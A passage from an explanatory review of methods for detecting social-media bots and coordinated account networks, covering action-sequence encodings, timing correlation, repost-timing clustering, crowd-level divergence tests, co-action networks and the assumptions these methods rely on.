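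The researchers also ran the program on sets of 5,000 accounts, of which 1% to 10% were bots, and it did worse when there were fewer bots. This test may be too harsh, because the team had only 3,474 genuine accounts and must have repeated some of them in each set. A repeated account shares its whole string with its copy, as two bots might.

Cresci and colleagues also tested how much the order of actions matters by shuffling each bot's actions at random 1,000 times. The bots' common substrings became shorter but stayed clearly longer than those of genuine accounts, because most of the bots' actions were of one type, while the genuine accounts used all three types about equally. So digital DNA partly measures how uneven the mix of actions is, not only their order.

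Real people can also use one action far more than the others. If two unrelated users each have 3,200 actions and 95% of them are reposts, they will usually share a run of about 100 letters or more by chance. For two users who mix the three actions evenly, the figure is about 14. The Rome bots' shared run of 774 letters is far longer than either, but a cut-off set by the steepest drop could still misclassify people who mostly repost as bots.

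Digital DNA doesn't record when actions happened, so two accounts that performed the same sequence a year apart match as well as two that performed it at the same time. It also requires exact matches, so a single different action breaks a shared substring. Cresci and colleagues suggest using the longest common subsequence instead, which allows gaps. They expect this to suit paid human spammers, whose habits vary more than those of software. The team later evolved simulated bots that could evade digital DNA.

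BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization) is a similar notation that also records pauses. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), T stands for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply, and a dot for a pause of, for example, more than a minute. A reply, a pause, a post, another pause and a repost are written as p.T.r. Other symbols can mark pauses of hours, days or weeks, and a separate alphabet records content such as links and hashtags.

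BLOC also allows looser comparisons. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) cuts the strings into two-letter words, so that p.T.r gives "p.", ".T", "T." and ".r", and describes each account by a list of numbers, one per word. Two accounts can then be similar without sharing any long sequence. But two-letter words lose longer patterns. For example, TrTpT and TpTrT contain the same words in a different order. BLOC only describes accounts, so its accuracy depends on the detector that researchers build on it.

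### Posting at nearly the same moments

DeBot detects bots using only the times of accounts' actions. Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen first published it in 2016 and describe it in *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System* (2017). They reasoned that people cannot stay closely synchronised for long, so accounts that do are probably bots.

Software rarely makes two accounts act in exactly the same second, because commands take varying amounts of time to reach a website. Suppose one account posts at seconds 10, 50 and 90 and another at seconds 13, 52 and 95. A second-by-second comparison shows no matches. DeBot uses warped correlation, which allows small shifts in time before measuring similarity, so the two accounts match closely.

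Comparing every pair of Twitter users in this way would take too long, so DeBot narrows the search. *System and methods for detecting bots real-time* (2019), a patent on the method, describes how DeBot collects each account's activity as a series over time and turns it into short codes, called hashes. Similar series tend to get the same code even when one lags behind the other, so the program can concentrate on accounts whose codes match.

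DeBot needs no labelled examples. Chavoshi and colleagues, who developed it, reported a precision of 94% and counted more than 710,000 bots it had found between August 2015 and February 2017, although Twitter gave them only about 1% of its data. Nobody knows how many it missed. It has little to correlate when an account posts rarely, and it doesn't match an operator's accounts if they post at different hours. A match is evidence of automation rather than deceit, since two honest news feeds that publish through the same scheduling software could also match.

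### The timing of reposts

In *RTbust*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) looked only at reposts, using the times of the original tweet and the repost. They collected every Italian-language repost on Twitter from 17 to 30 June 2018, about 10 million from 1.4 million users, and kept the 63,762 users who averaged between two and 50 reposts a day. Many of the most active accounts were bots, but these were openly automated and did not seem to be promoting anything together.

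When the researchers plotted the time of each repost against the time of the original tweet, most genuine users showed short, irregular delays. Suspicious accounts showed regular patterns. Some reposted almost everything within seconds. Others worked in sessions of equal length with equal breaks, or went far back through a feed, reposting old tweets one after another.

RTbust is designed to find such patterns without being told what they look like. It works in three steps:

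1. It writes each user's two weeks as a series with one value per second. The value is 0 if the user did nothing. If the user reposted something, the value is the publication time of the original tweet, in seconds since the start. It then replaces each run of zeros with one negative number giving the length of the run. A user who reposts at second 100 a tweet from second 40, and at second 250 a tweet from second 200, gets the series −100, 40, −149, 200.
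2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to squeeze each series into eight numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. Regular patterns survive this compression better than irregular ones.
3. A clustering program looks for dense groups of users whose eight numbers are similar. RTbust labels everyone in a cluster as a bot and everyone else as human, on the assumption that people vary too much to form dense groups.

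RTbust does not check which tweets an account reposted, but it can detect shared targets indirectly because two accounts that repost the same tweets have the same publication times in their series.

The researchers labelled about 1,000 of the accounts by hand, 51% of them as bots, and compared several methods on this set. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low.

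| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTbust | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.869 | 0.757 |
| Digital DNA, with a cut-off learned from labelled accounts | 0.656 | 0.898 | 0.758 | 0.454 |
| Botometer | 0.695 | 0.310 | 0.429 | 0.205 |
| HoloScope, which looks for dense blocks in a graph of accounts and tweets | 0.286 | 0.005 | 0.010 | −0.041 |
| Flagging the accounts with the highest repost rates | 0.353 | 0.359 | 0.356 | −0.312 |
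| RTbust with a simpler compression method (PCA) | 0.511 | 0.951 | 0.665 | 0.045 |

Digital DNA found more of the bots than RTbust did, but its precision implies that it also flagged about half of the genuine users, compared with 2% in the Rome mix. The accounts in this test were all regular reposters, so many of the people probably had the lopsided strings that match by chance. Repost volume did not help identify the bots either, because heavy reposting was more common among the labelled people than among the labelled bots.

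RTbust's main assumption is that people look too varied to cluster, but whether they do depends on how the program describes them. In the bottom row of the table, the program used PCA, a standard way of reducing many numbers to a few, and put nearly every account into a cluster, including those run by people. The researchers also chose the number of features and the minimum cluster size by checking which settings scored best on the same labelled accounts, so RTbust would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

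RTbust also found two groups that nobody had labelled. One was 44 accounts that had no real profile pictures and reposted almost nothing but tweets from Peugeot Italy, Citroën Italy and a motoring site. The other was almost 300 accounts that mostly reposted the pop singer Valerio Scanu and an account called ArmataScanu, or "Scanu's army". Mazza and colleagues call both groups botnets. Their evidence for the second is the profiles and repost patterns that they associate with automation, but the name ArmataScanu suggests a fan club, and devoted fans might also go through a singer's feed reposting everything.

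RTbust cannot detect accounts that write original posts or replies but seldom repost, or groups with fewer than about ten members. The eight numbers have no plain meaning, so they don't show why an account received its label. Mazza and colleagues suggest that analysts look at the plot of repost times instead.

### Accounts whose actions predict each other

DeBot and SynchroTrap both need someone to set the maximum time between two matching actions. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours*, tried to avoid such a limit. Their model, AMDN-HAGE, receives only a list of which account acted and when, and learns how well one account's actions predict another's, whether the gap is minutes or weeks.

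An older statistical model, the Hawkes process, expresses the same idea in a formula:

rate of account i at time t = μ(i) + sum over earlier actions of α(i, j) × κ(time since the action)

Here μ(i) is the rate at which account i acts without influence from other accounts, α(i, j) is how much an action by account j raises that rate, and κ makes the effect fade with time. If account i tends to act soon after account j, α(i, j) is high. AMDN-HAGE replaces this fixed formula with a neural network that uses the sequence of past actions to predict when the next action will happen and which account will take it.

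To make these predictions, the network gives every account a list of numbers that summarises its behaviour. The other half of the model treats these lists as coming from a few hidden groups, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. Training alternates between fitting the groups to the current lists and adjusting the network and the lists so that they predict the actions well and also fit the groups. An unusually small or tight group is the suspected operation.

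The test data contained 312 accounts that belonged to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election, and 1,713 other accounts that had discussed the election. The agency's accounts made up about 15% of the total, so flagging accounts at random would have a precision of about 0.15.

| Method | Labelled accounts needed | Precision | Recall | AUC |
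|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping accounts that shared the same content | no | 0.206 | 0.510 | 0.592 |
| Grouping accounts by patterns of posts, reposts and replies | no | 0.205 | 0.228 | 0.535 |
| Hawkes process | no | 0.387 | 0.365 | 0.694 |
| AMDN-HAGE | no | 0.941 | 0.558 | 0.898 |
| Hawkes process plus a classifier | yes | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.925 |
| AMDN-HAGE plus a classifier | yes | 0.752 | 0.789 | 0.926 |

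Grouping accounts by their patterns of action, a method similar to digital DNA, did little better than chance. This may be because people, rather than software, ran many of the Russian accounts. AMDN-HAGE was far more precise than the other methods that use no labels, though it missed 44% of the Russian accounts. With labelled examples, however, the much simpler Hawkes process did almost as well.

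The Russian accounts predicted each other's actions more strongly than other pairs did, and the effect usually faded faster. A small share of these links lasted more than 2,000 hours, or nearly three months. A detector with a time window of an hour or a day would miss them.

The model measures how well one account's activity predicts another's, which doesn't show that anyone controls them. Two strangers who both react to the evening news will also act at predictable intervals. *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021), which applied AMDN-HAGE to posts about vaccines and found two small suspicious groups, allows for this in its assumptions. It counts accounts as coordinating if they are centrally controlled, colluding or merely "jointly motivated", a definition that also covers sincere activists.

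Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the model to 119,298 accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19. It picked out two unusual groups. The larger, with about 5,500 accounts, spread claims that the pandemic was a hoax, along with slogans against masks and vaccines. The smaller, with about 3,700 accounts, had "Resist", the slogan of a liberal movement against the US president, among its most distinctive hashtags. The researchers found no link between this group and disinformation.

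Nobody had labelled these accounts, so the researchers checked how many Twitter had suspended. About 12% of each group had been suspended, compared with 7.5% overall, which is a real but modest difference. The group that looked like ordinary politics had slightly more suspensions than the group that spread conspiracy theories. Twitter had linked only about five accounts in each group to a government.

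### Testing a crowd without naming the fakes

All of these methods need accounts with a history to compare, but an operator can keep a stock of nearly empty accounts and use each one once. In *Strength in Numbers*, Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues (2015) argue that no method can reliably tell such an account from that of a real person who signed up and lost interest, so they test the whole crowd behind a rating or a follower count.

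Their system, Stamper, describes a crowd by how some property is spread among its members, such as their follower counts or the dates on which they joined. It averages the spreads of crowds that are probably honest and measures how far a new crowd differs from that average. The measure is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P and Q are the shares of the two crowds in each category:

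divergence = sum over categories of [P × log(P/Q) + Q × log(Q/P)]

Suppose half of a typical crowd joined before 2011 and half later. A crowd split 45% to 55% has a divergence of 0.01, while one split 10% to 90% has a divergence of 0.88. Stamper flags a crowd if its divergence exceeds the upper quartile of all crowds' divergences by more than three times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles.

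Join dates are useful because the site records them and nobody can change them later. An operator can buy followers for a fake account but can't make the account older. Viswanath and colleagues found sellers who charged $0.09 for a Twitter account with no history and $1 for one that was four years old. On Facebook the prices were $0.51 and $15.

Stamper was tested on 3,579 San Francisco businesses with more than 100 Yelp reviews each, using eight properties of the reviewers, such as their number of friends. Reviews hidden by Yelp's own filter were treated as evidence of tampering.

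| Share of reviews Yelp had hidden | Businesses | Flagged by Stamper |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54 | 3 (5.6%) |
| up to 10% | 2,280 | 68 (3.0%) |
| 10% to 30% | 1,089 | 161 (14.8%) |
| 30% to 50% | 82 | 58 (70.7%) |
| more than 50% | 74 | 72 (97.3%) |

Stamper found nearly all the heavily tampered businesses but few of the lightly tampered ones. Its false alarm rate is uncertain, because only 54 businesses had no hidden reviews and the researchers also used those 54 to define what an honest crowd looks like.

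Stamper examined the followers of 69,409 Twitter accounts that each had more than 1,000 followers, using the followers of verified accounts as the baseline for an untampered following. It flagged 620 accounts based on their followers' follower counts and 1,129 based on their followers' join dates. Only 49 accounts were in both sets, so the two properties exposed different kinds of tampering.

The researchers then inspected 50 accounts from each set. In the follower-count set, 48 were popular users who traded follows with one another, and only two had many obviously fake followers. In the join-date set, 33 had many followers who had joined within the same day or week, and 15 of the other 17 also looked suspicious. When the researchers bought 1,000 followers for each of ten test accounts, nine of the accounts received followers who had mostly joined on the same day or within a few days of one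 another.

Stamper cannot identify which members of a crowd are fake, because some real people also have few followers or joined recently. A site could use Stamper's result to put a warning on a business, but would need other evidence before suspending anyone. On Twitter, the researchers used clusters of join dates to identify 23 million suspected fake followers. Over six months, Twitter suspended 36% of the accounts in such clusters, compared with 0.38% of other accounts. The test is also unreliable for crowds of fewer than about 100 people and for larger ones in which less than a tenth of the members are fake.

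## How are networks of coordinated accounts built from shared content?

Each detector described so far uses one kind of similarity between accounts, such as liking the same Pages or posting at nearly the same times. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general procedure that can use almost any kind, and treats SynchroTrap and DeBot as special cases of it.

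A coordination network is a graph that links two accounts if they behaved alike, whether or not they follow or reply to each other. Most such networks are built from co-actions, in which two accounts do the same thing to the same item, such as reposting the same post or sharing the same web link.

Interest in these networks grew after 2018, when Facebook introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for groups that work together to mislead others about their identity or activities. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey whose 2026 edition covers 125 papers, found that most detection methods build a network, usually in four steps:

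1. Select the accounts to study.
2. Link the accounts that share co-actions, and give each link a weight that reflects how similar the two accounts are.
3. Remove links that are weak or probably accidental.
4. Search for communities, which are groups of accounts with stronger links to each other than to the rest of the network.

For the last step, some researchers treat each connected set of accounts as a group, as SynchroTrap does. Most instead use an algorithm such as Louvain or Leiden, which looks for the division of the network with the highest modularity. Modularity compares the weight of links inside the groups with the weight expected if the same accounts were linked at random.

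### Five kinds of shared behaviour

Pacheco and colleagues begin with a conjecture about what independent people would be unlikely to do. They tested five conjectures on Twitter data.

| What the accounts shared | Subject of the data | Minimum activity | Similarity | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | accounts looked up on Botometer | 10 records | number of names shared | all |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | Jaccard | strongest 1% |
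| Sequences of hashtags | 2018 US midterm elections | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags in a day | identical sequence | all |
| Reposts | the White Helmets, Syrian rescue volunteers | 10 reposts | cosine, weighted | strongest 0.5% |
| Half-hour periods of activity | cryptocurrencies | 8 tweets | cosine, weighted | strongest 0.5% |

When a Twitter user changes their account name, someone else can take the old one. The researchers found 7,879 accounts that had shared names with others. One group of six accounts rotated seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and tried to raise money from both sides. In some star-shaped groups, a name moved from an ordinary account to a central one and later moved back. The researchers presume that the central account had hijacked the name and returned it for a ransom.

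The program reduced each image to 384 numbers describing its colours, so copies with slightly different brightness or cropping still matched. It found 315 suspicious accounts in three groups, one supporting the Hong Kong protests and two opposing them.

The hashtag test assumes that operators can reword their messages but still need the same hashtags to reach an audience. Over three months, 1,809 accounts used the same sequence of at least five hashtags as another account on the same day. The largest group on 22 October 2018 had 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent the president a message on its users' behalf after a gun death. These accounts presumably belonged to supporters of gun control who chose to use the app.

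The repost network also contained one group that spread messages supporting the White Helmets and another that spread messages against them. The timing network linked accounts that were active in the same half-hours, whatever they posted. Some of the accounts it linked promoted cryptocurrencies, apparently to sell them at a higher price, but most of its dense clusters were spam or advertising on other subjects.

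The procedure can find accounts that act alike, but people still have to read the posts to work out why, and Pacheco and colleagues recommend doing this for every suspicious group. They could compute Botometer scores for the name, image and hashtag cases, and in two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts scored as human. This suggests that people ran many of them, although Botometer had also given human-like scores to most of the Rome bots.

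The researchers estimated precision by labelling accounts themselves. Raising the minimum activity improved precision for images. For reposts, precision was high at any minimum, but the researchers explain that every account sharing many reposts was suspicious in that context, which makes the check nearly circular, like the labelling of the Rome bots.

### Choosing accounts and co-actions

Researchers usually compare only the most active accounts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. For *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) collected 11 million tweets by 1.2 million users in the month before the vote. Comparing all of these users would have meant about 700 billion pairs. They kept only the 1% who reposted most, which reduced the number of pairs to 58 million. These 10,782 accounts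 produced 39% of the tweets and 44% of the reposts. Such a sample covers much of the conversation with far less computation, but it misses any operation that spreads its reposts thinly over many accounts.

The survey by Mannocci and colleagues found that reposting the same post is the most common co-action. Others include sharing the same link, hashtag or image, posting near-identical text, mentioning or replying to the same account, and reporting the same user to the platform. On TikTok, researchers have linked accounts that build their own videos around the same clip.

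Some researchers link two accounts only if both perform the same compound action, such as using the same hashtag and the same link in one post. Unrelated accounts are less likely to do this by chance, so each match is stronger evidence, but the requirement misses looser forms of coordination.

A few papers build networks of posts, images or hashtags instead of accounts. Each item can be traced to the accounts that posted it, so these networks also identify groups of accounts. This can help when a campaign runs on several platforms, because researchers can compare the content without first working out which accounts belong to the same person.

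### Discounting popular posts

The most common measure of similarity in the survey is the number of co-actions. It is easy to understand, but it favours very active accounts and treats all items alike. Two accounts that repost the same obscure message have a more suspicious connection than two that repost a prime minister's victory speech.

Many researchers therefore use a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which search engines use to give rare words more influence than common ones. Here the posts play the part of words:

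w(A, p) = n(A, p) × ln(N / d(p))

N is the number of accounts in the data, n(A, p) is how often account A shared post p, and d(p) is the number of accounts that shared it. Each account becomes a list of these weights, one per post. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity(A, B) = sum of [w(A, p) × w(B, p)] / (√(sum of w(A, p)²) × √(sum of w(B, p)²))

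The result is 0 if the accounts have no post in common and 1 if their lists are proportional.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 accounts shared a viral post, and four accounts shared each obscure post. The viral post gets a weight of ln(1,000/900), or 0.105, and each obscure post gets ln(1,000/4), or 5.52. Account A shared the viral post and two obscure ones. Account B shared the viral post and a different obscure one.

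Without weighting, every post counts as 1, and the similarity is 1 / (√3 × √2), or 0.41. With weighting, it is 0.105² / (7.81 × 5.52), or about 0.0003. If B's obscure post had been one of A's, the unweighted similarity would have been 0.82 and the weighted one 0.71. Weighting therefore removes almost all of the similarity in the accidental match but only a little in the suspicious one.

Giving popular posts less weight doesn't help with accounts that have shared very little. If two accounts have each shared only the same viral post, their lists are proportional and their similarity is 1, however small the post's weight. This is why Pacheco and colleagues set a minimum level of activity before comparing accounts.

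### Choosing a time window

Many methods count two matching actions as a co-action only if they fall within the same time window. The survey describes three ways to place the windows:

- Adjacent windows divide the period into separate blocks, such as one block per hour. This is quick, but if one account reposts at 11:59 and another at 12:01, the two actions fall into different blocks and don't match.
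- Evenly spaced overlapping windows start at regular intervals shorter than their own length. If a one-hour window starts every 15 minutes, any two actions up to 45 minutes apart share at least one window. Actions 45 to 60 minutes apart may or may not match, depending on when they happened.
- Action-driven windows open whenever an account acts. With a one-hour window, every pair of matching actions up to an hour apart counts.

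Overlapping time windows catch more pairs but take more computing. Window lengths in the survey run from one second to a week, and one paper tried lengths of up to 11 days.

Time windows vary widely, partly because researchers look for different things. Software can make a hundred accounts repost a message within seconds, and unconnected people rarely do that, so a short window gives strong evidence. Supporters of a cause may take hours or days to see a post, so studying them requires a longer window. The choice also depends on the data. Pacheco and colleagues chose half an hour for their cryptocurrency study because shorter periods gave few matches and took longer to compute, while whole days gave many false matches. Nizzoli and colleagues set no window, so two accounts could match by reposting the same tweet weeks apart.

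Few papers have tested how much the length of the time window matters. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) built repost networks for 14 known influence operations, using seven windows from ten seconds to one day. They then checked whether each community consisted mostly of the operation's accounts.

The right window length depended on the operation. In the datasets for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and for Ghana and Nigeria, more than 80% of short windows contained a community dominated by the operation. In the Armenian dataset and one of the two Venezuelan ones, almost no short windows did, and the operation became visible only in longer ones. Longer windows also brought more ordinary users into the communities, so precision generally fell.

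However, the precision figures make short windows look better than they are. Panayiotou and colleagues calculated precision only for windows that contained at least one community dominated by the operation. Windows in which the method found only ordinary users did not lower the score, but someone searching for an unknown operation would have to sort through those too.

Overlapping the windows made little difference to precision or recall. Panayiotou and colleagues conclude that adjacent windows are good enough, and they need less computation. But their program merged the networks from each pair of neighbouring windows before searching for communities. They note that this may already have corrected some of the errors that overlap is meant to prevent.

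An alternative is to give a co-action less weight as the gap between the two actions grows. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, use a separate decay rate for each kind of action. They choose the rate that gives the highest modularity, assuming that it best reveals the communities created by coordinated timing. This avoids guessing the timescale, but it favours whichever one divides the accounts most cleanly. In a heated election, that could be the one that best separates two parties' supporters.

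### Deciding which links to keep

Even with weighting and time windows, a network usually has far too many links, most of them weak. The simplest filter removes every link below a fixed similarity threshold. Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers usually choose this threshold with little theoretical basis, and that a threshold suited to one dataset or co-action rarely suits another. Hashtags, for example, produce many more matches than reposts.

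Nizzoli and colleagues tested fixed similarity cut-offs on their election network. A minimum similarity of 0.9, a value from earlier work by Pacheco's team, left only six links. More links remained as the cut-off fell to 0.7 and 0.5, but the Conservative group grew much faster than the Labour group or a group of pension campaigners. The choice of cut-off would therefore have changed which side looked more coordinated.

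This comparison puts the earlier method at a disadvantage. In their study of the White Helmets, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of links, regardless of their similarity. The same rule would have left at least 1,300 links in the election network. However, a percentage cutoff always keeps some links, even when the data contain no coordinated accounts.

Researchers can also connect each account only to the few accounts most similar to it. This adapts to each part of the network, but they still have to decide how many neighbours to keep.

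Nizzoli and colleagues used a statistical filter that Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani had published in 2009. It tests whether a link is unusually strong for the account it belongs to:

α = (1 − w / s)^(k − 1)

Here w is the weight of the link, s is the total weight of all the account's links, and k is their number. α is the chance that a given link would receive at least this large a share if the account's total weight were divided among its links at random. The filter keeps links with a small α. If an account has ten links and one carries half of the total weight, that link's α is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, so the filter keeps it. If all ten links are equally strong, each has an α of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and none stands out.

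This rule keeps meaningful links among accounts that are only mildly similar, which a high fixed cut-off would delete. However, it compares a link with the account's other links rather than with the similarity that independent people would show, for which there is no accepted null model.

The filter left 276,775 links in the election network, and Louvain found seven communities in it. The four large ones were Conservatives, Labour supporters, Scottish nationalists and people urging tactical votes against the Conservatives. Of the three small ones, one campaigned for women affected by a rise in the pension age, one protested against a tax known as the loan charge, and one attacked Labour over antisemitism.

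### Scoring the degree of coordination

Nizzoli and colleagues measured how strongly each community was coordinated, instead of dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated. Their program raises the minimum similarity for a link in small steps. At each step it removes the links below the minimum, drops accounts with no links left, and runs Louvain again, starting from the previous communities. The degree of coordination at each step is the share of the network's links weaker than the current minimum. At 0.9, only the strongest tenth of the links remain.

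As the minimum rises, a loosely connected community loses members steadily, while a tightly coordinated one keeps almost all of its members and then collapses. The tax protesters kept most of their members up to about 0.9, and the accounts attacking Labour did so up to about 0.55. The pension campaigners lost members throughout, but the links among those who remained became much denser at about 0.8, which suggests a well-organised core.

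The scores show differences that a single cut-off would hide. Labour and the Conservatives each had a small, strongly coordinated core and many loosely connected supporters. Among Scottish nationalists, the most similar accounts were scattered across the community and had few links to each other, so they were probably not working together.

The most coordinated communities were small groups of activists and political opponents, not the main parties' supporters. Bot scores hardly changed with the degree of coordination, although the tax protesters scored somewhat higher than the rest. The method ranks groups by how similarly their members act, so a high rank is not evidence that a group is fake.

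### Combining several kinds of co-action

An operation may use some accounts to repost the same tweets and others to share the same links. Most papers in the survey use one kind of co-action at a time, so their methods would detect only part of such an operation. A multiplex network instead has the same accounts in several layers, one for each kind of co-action.

Researchers often flatten the layers into one network before they search for communities. The simplest method links two accounts if they are linked in any layer, so it treats a pair connected only by a hashtag the same as a pair that shares reposts, links, hashtags and text. Adding up the link weights across layers keeps more of this information. Iannucci and colleagues instead use a version of the Leiden algorithm that finds communities across the layers without flattening them.

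The evidence that extra layers help is mixed. When Pacheco and colleagues combined reposts with shared links in the White Helmets data, they got separate clusters, which suggests that different groups used different methods. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues combined several kinds of co-action to find accounts that belonged to known influence operations. The combined network did not necessarily do better on any one operation, but it made their model more reliable across different operations. That reliability is probably more useful than better results on one operation, because someone looking for a new operation doesn't know in advance which co-action will expose it.

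Luceri and colleagues also filtered out whole accounts instead of links, keeping those with high eigenvector centrality. This score is high when an account has strong links to other accounts that also score high. They reasoned that an operation's accounts are similar to many accounts that are themselves similar to many others. On average, this filter raised F1 by 0.17 and AUC by 0.11 compared with filtering links.

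### Groups that change over time

A network that combines a month of activity shows which accounts acted alike, but not whether the same accounts stayed in the same groups over that time. Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior*, returned to the UK election data and built a network for each week-long window, starting a new window every day. They then joined the networks into a single structure and used an algorithm to track communities from one window to the next.

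The results broadly agreed with the earlier study. Five of its seven communities each shared more than 60% of their members with one of the new communities. But the old Labour community split into three, which discussed similar subjects and were active at different times.

Some communities stayed roughly the same size while many of their members were replaced. About half of the users belonged to more than one community during the month, mostly politically similar ones. The researchers found even more movement in data from the 2020 US election. For most communities in the two elections, the month-long version poorly reflected who belonged at a given time.

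Tardelli and colleagues call users "influenced" if they moved to another community and stayed there for at least a third of the period. But the data show only that these users started to repost different tweets, which they might have done because the campaign had moved on to another subject.

The researchers also tested the method on an influence operation in Honduras, where they knew which accounts were fake. F1 ranged from 0.75 to 0.91, depending on the length and spacing of the time windows, compared with 0.82 for a single combined network. Tracking changes over time could therefore make detection better or worse. The best result came from three-day windows that started every two days, but identifying those settings required the labels. The week-long windows used for the elections might not be the best choice for an influence operation.

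### Models that learn from the network

Researchers still have to interpret the communities, and a large network may contain hundreds. Some therefore train a model to recognise accounts from influence operations by their position in the network. The training examples usually come from operations that Twitter identified and released data on.

One common approach uses node2vec, which takes many short random walks along the links of a network. It gives each account a list of numbers, and accounts that often appear on the same walks get similar lists. A standard classifier learns from these lists which accounts belong to an operation. Luceri and colleagues applied this approach to their combined network. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) applied it to one operation attributed to Iran and one attributed to China, with several ways of building the network. A version that follows changes in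 behaviour over time consistently did better than versions that ignore those changes.

As Mannocci and colleagues describe it, IOHunter (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2025) builds its network in the same way as the earlier work by Luceri's team, but also uses information about what each account writes. It feeds both into a graph neural network, which starts with a list of numbers describing each account and repeatedly updates each list by mixing in the lists of linked accounts. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect accounts two links away. The model then uses these numbers to classify each account as part of an operation or not.

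This design uses more information than a network or a text classifier alone. It can flag an account with unremarkable posts because of its connections, or pass over an account that shares many reposts with an operation because it writes about other things. But like a supervised bot detector, the model may miss operations that differ from those in its training data.

The model's output also depends on every earlier choice. It has no neighbours to use in classifying an account that posted too little to enter the sample or had no links left after filtering.

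## What do the methods assume, and when do ordinary users break the assumptions?

Group detectors infer that someone is running accounts together because the accounts behave alike. This inference relies on up to five assumptions, and different methods need different ones.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's accounts must converge on common targets | CopyCatch, SynchroTrap, CatchSync, LEAS, most coordination networks | The accounts work on separate targets |
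| Accounts are scarce enough to be reused | CopyCatch, SynchroTrap, LEAS, and every method that compares long histories | Accounts are cheap enough to use once |
| Independent people behave differently from one another | Every method that groups similar accounts | Strangers react to the same event or support the same cause |
| Enough of the group is visible | All | The group is small, or works partly on another platform |
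| Strong coordination signals deception | Any system that labels or penalises a group because its members act alike | Fans, activists or colleagues cooperate openly |

Some methods don't assume that an operator's accounts have common targets. Digital DNA, DeBot, RTbust and AMDN-HAGE compare the order or timing of actions, so they assume instead that the accounts share a routine. Viswanath and colleagues built Stamper for accounts that an operator uses once, so it requires neither common targets nor reuse. It assumes that honest crowds resemble one another in their mix of join dates or follower counts, rather than that honest people differ.

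The number of accounts in a group that must be visible ranges from about ten for RTbust to 200 for SynchroTrap. Part of a group may also be on a platform that nobody is examining. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of a hate attack that organisers plan in a private chat group and carry out in the comments on another site. Most of the studies in their survey analysed Twitter, and only a few followed a campaign across platforms.

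Whether operators must reuse accounts and share targets depends on their costs. The assumptions about independence and deception concern ordinary users, who can break them without hiding anything.

### People who act alike without a plan

Strangers often do the same thing at the same time because they are responding to the same event. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, call this organic synchronisation. Their examples are viral trends, memes and hashtags, which spread through shared emotion or identity without anyone directing them.

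A network built from shared links or near-identical text would tightly connect accounts that have ordinary reasons to post the same thing. Newsrooms that subscribe to the same agency may publish the same story, with the same headline, within minutes of its release. After an earthquake, volunteers and official accounts repost the same shelter addresses and phone numbers. Many methods require repeated matches to rule out coincidence, but fans of the same singer can also match repeatedly, because they may repost every new single within minutes, year after year.

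A shorter time window removes some of these matches, but it also hides operations that act more slowly.

When activists post the same hashtag at noon because a campaign asked them to, they really are coordinating, and a detector is correct to flag them as coordinated. But that doesn't mean the campaign is fake.

### The missing null model

To decide whether two accounts are suspiciously similar, researchers need to know how similar the accounts of two unconnected people would be. A null model supplies that baseline, but Mannocci and colleagues report that the field has no well-defined one. Three of the definitions they collected depend on this unspecified baseline. Nizzoli's team looks for "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional" similarity, Pacheco's for a "surprising lack of independence", and another team for "anomalous" levels of coincidence.

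Suppose 1,000 accounts each repost 50 posts out of 10,000, and a researcher calls two accounts coordinated if they have at least five reposts in common. If every account chooses at random from all the posts, the chance that two accounts have five or more in common is about five in a million. Only two or three of the roughly 500,000 pairs would meet the cut-off, so it looks strict under this assumption.

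If the accounts instead all support one party and choose only from the 500 posts that favour it, two accounts share five posts on average. About 58% of pairs then meet the cut-off, although, as in the first case, nobody has coordinated.

The second picture is closer to real politics, but its result depends on how many posts the supporters choose from, a number researchers rarely know. People also repost popular messages more than obscure ones, are awake at similar hours, and see what the accounts they follow have shared. Each of these factors makes the activity of unconnected people more alike. If a null model leaves one out, the effect of that factor will look like coordination.

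Without an agreed model, researchers set cut-offs by judgement. Di Marco and colleagues reused the data on the 2019 UK election with labels from an earlier study, which counted accounts as coordinated if their similarity was in the top 1%. Such a rule labels some accounts as coordinated in any conversation, so the reported share of coordinated accounts in a debate partly depends on the cut-off.

Researchers could estimate a null model from the behaviour of ordinary groups, but few have studied them. The survey by Mannocci and colleagues found no studies of harmless coordination that arises spontaneously among real people. The closest substitute is a control group. For their second dataset, on state-backed operations, Di Marco and colleagues used a public collection that pairs each operation with accounts that used the same hashtags at the same time but took no part in it. Such controls account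 for shared interest in a subject, but they don't show how a detector would classify a fan club or a protest movement, because the collection's compilers did not select them as organised groups.

### What platforms count as deception

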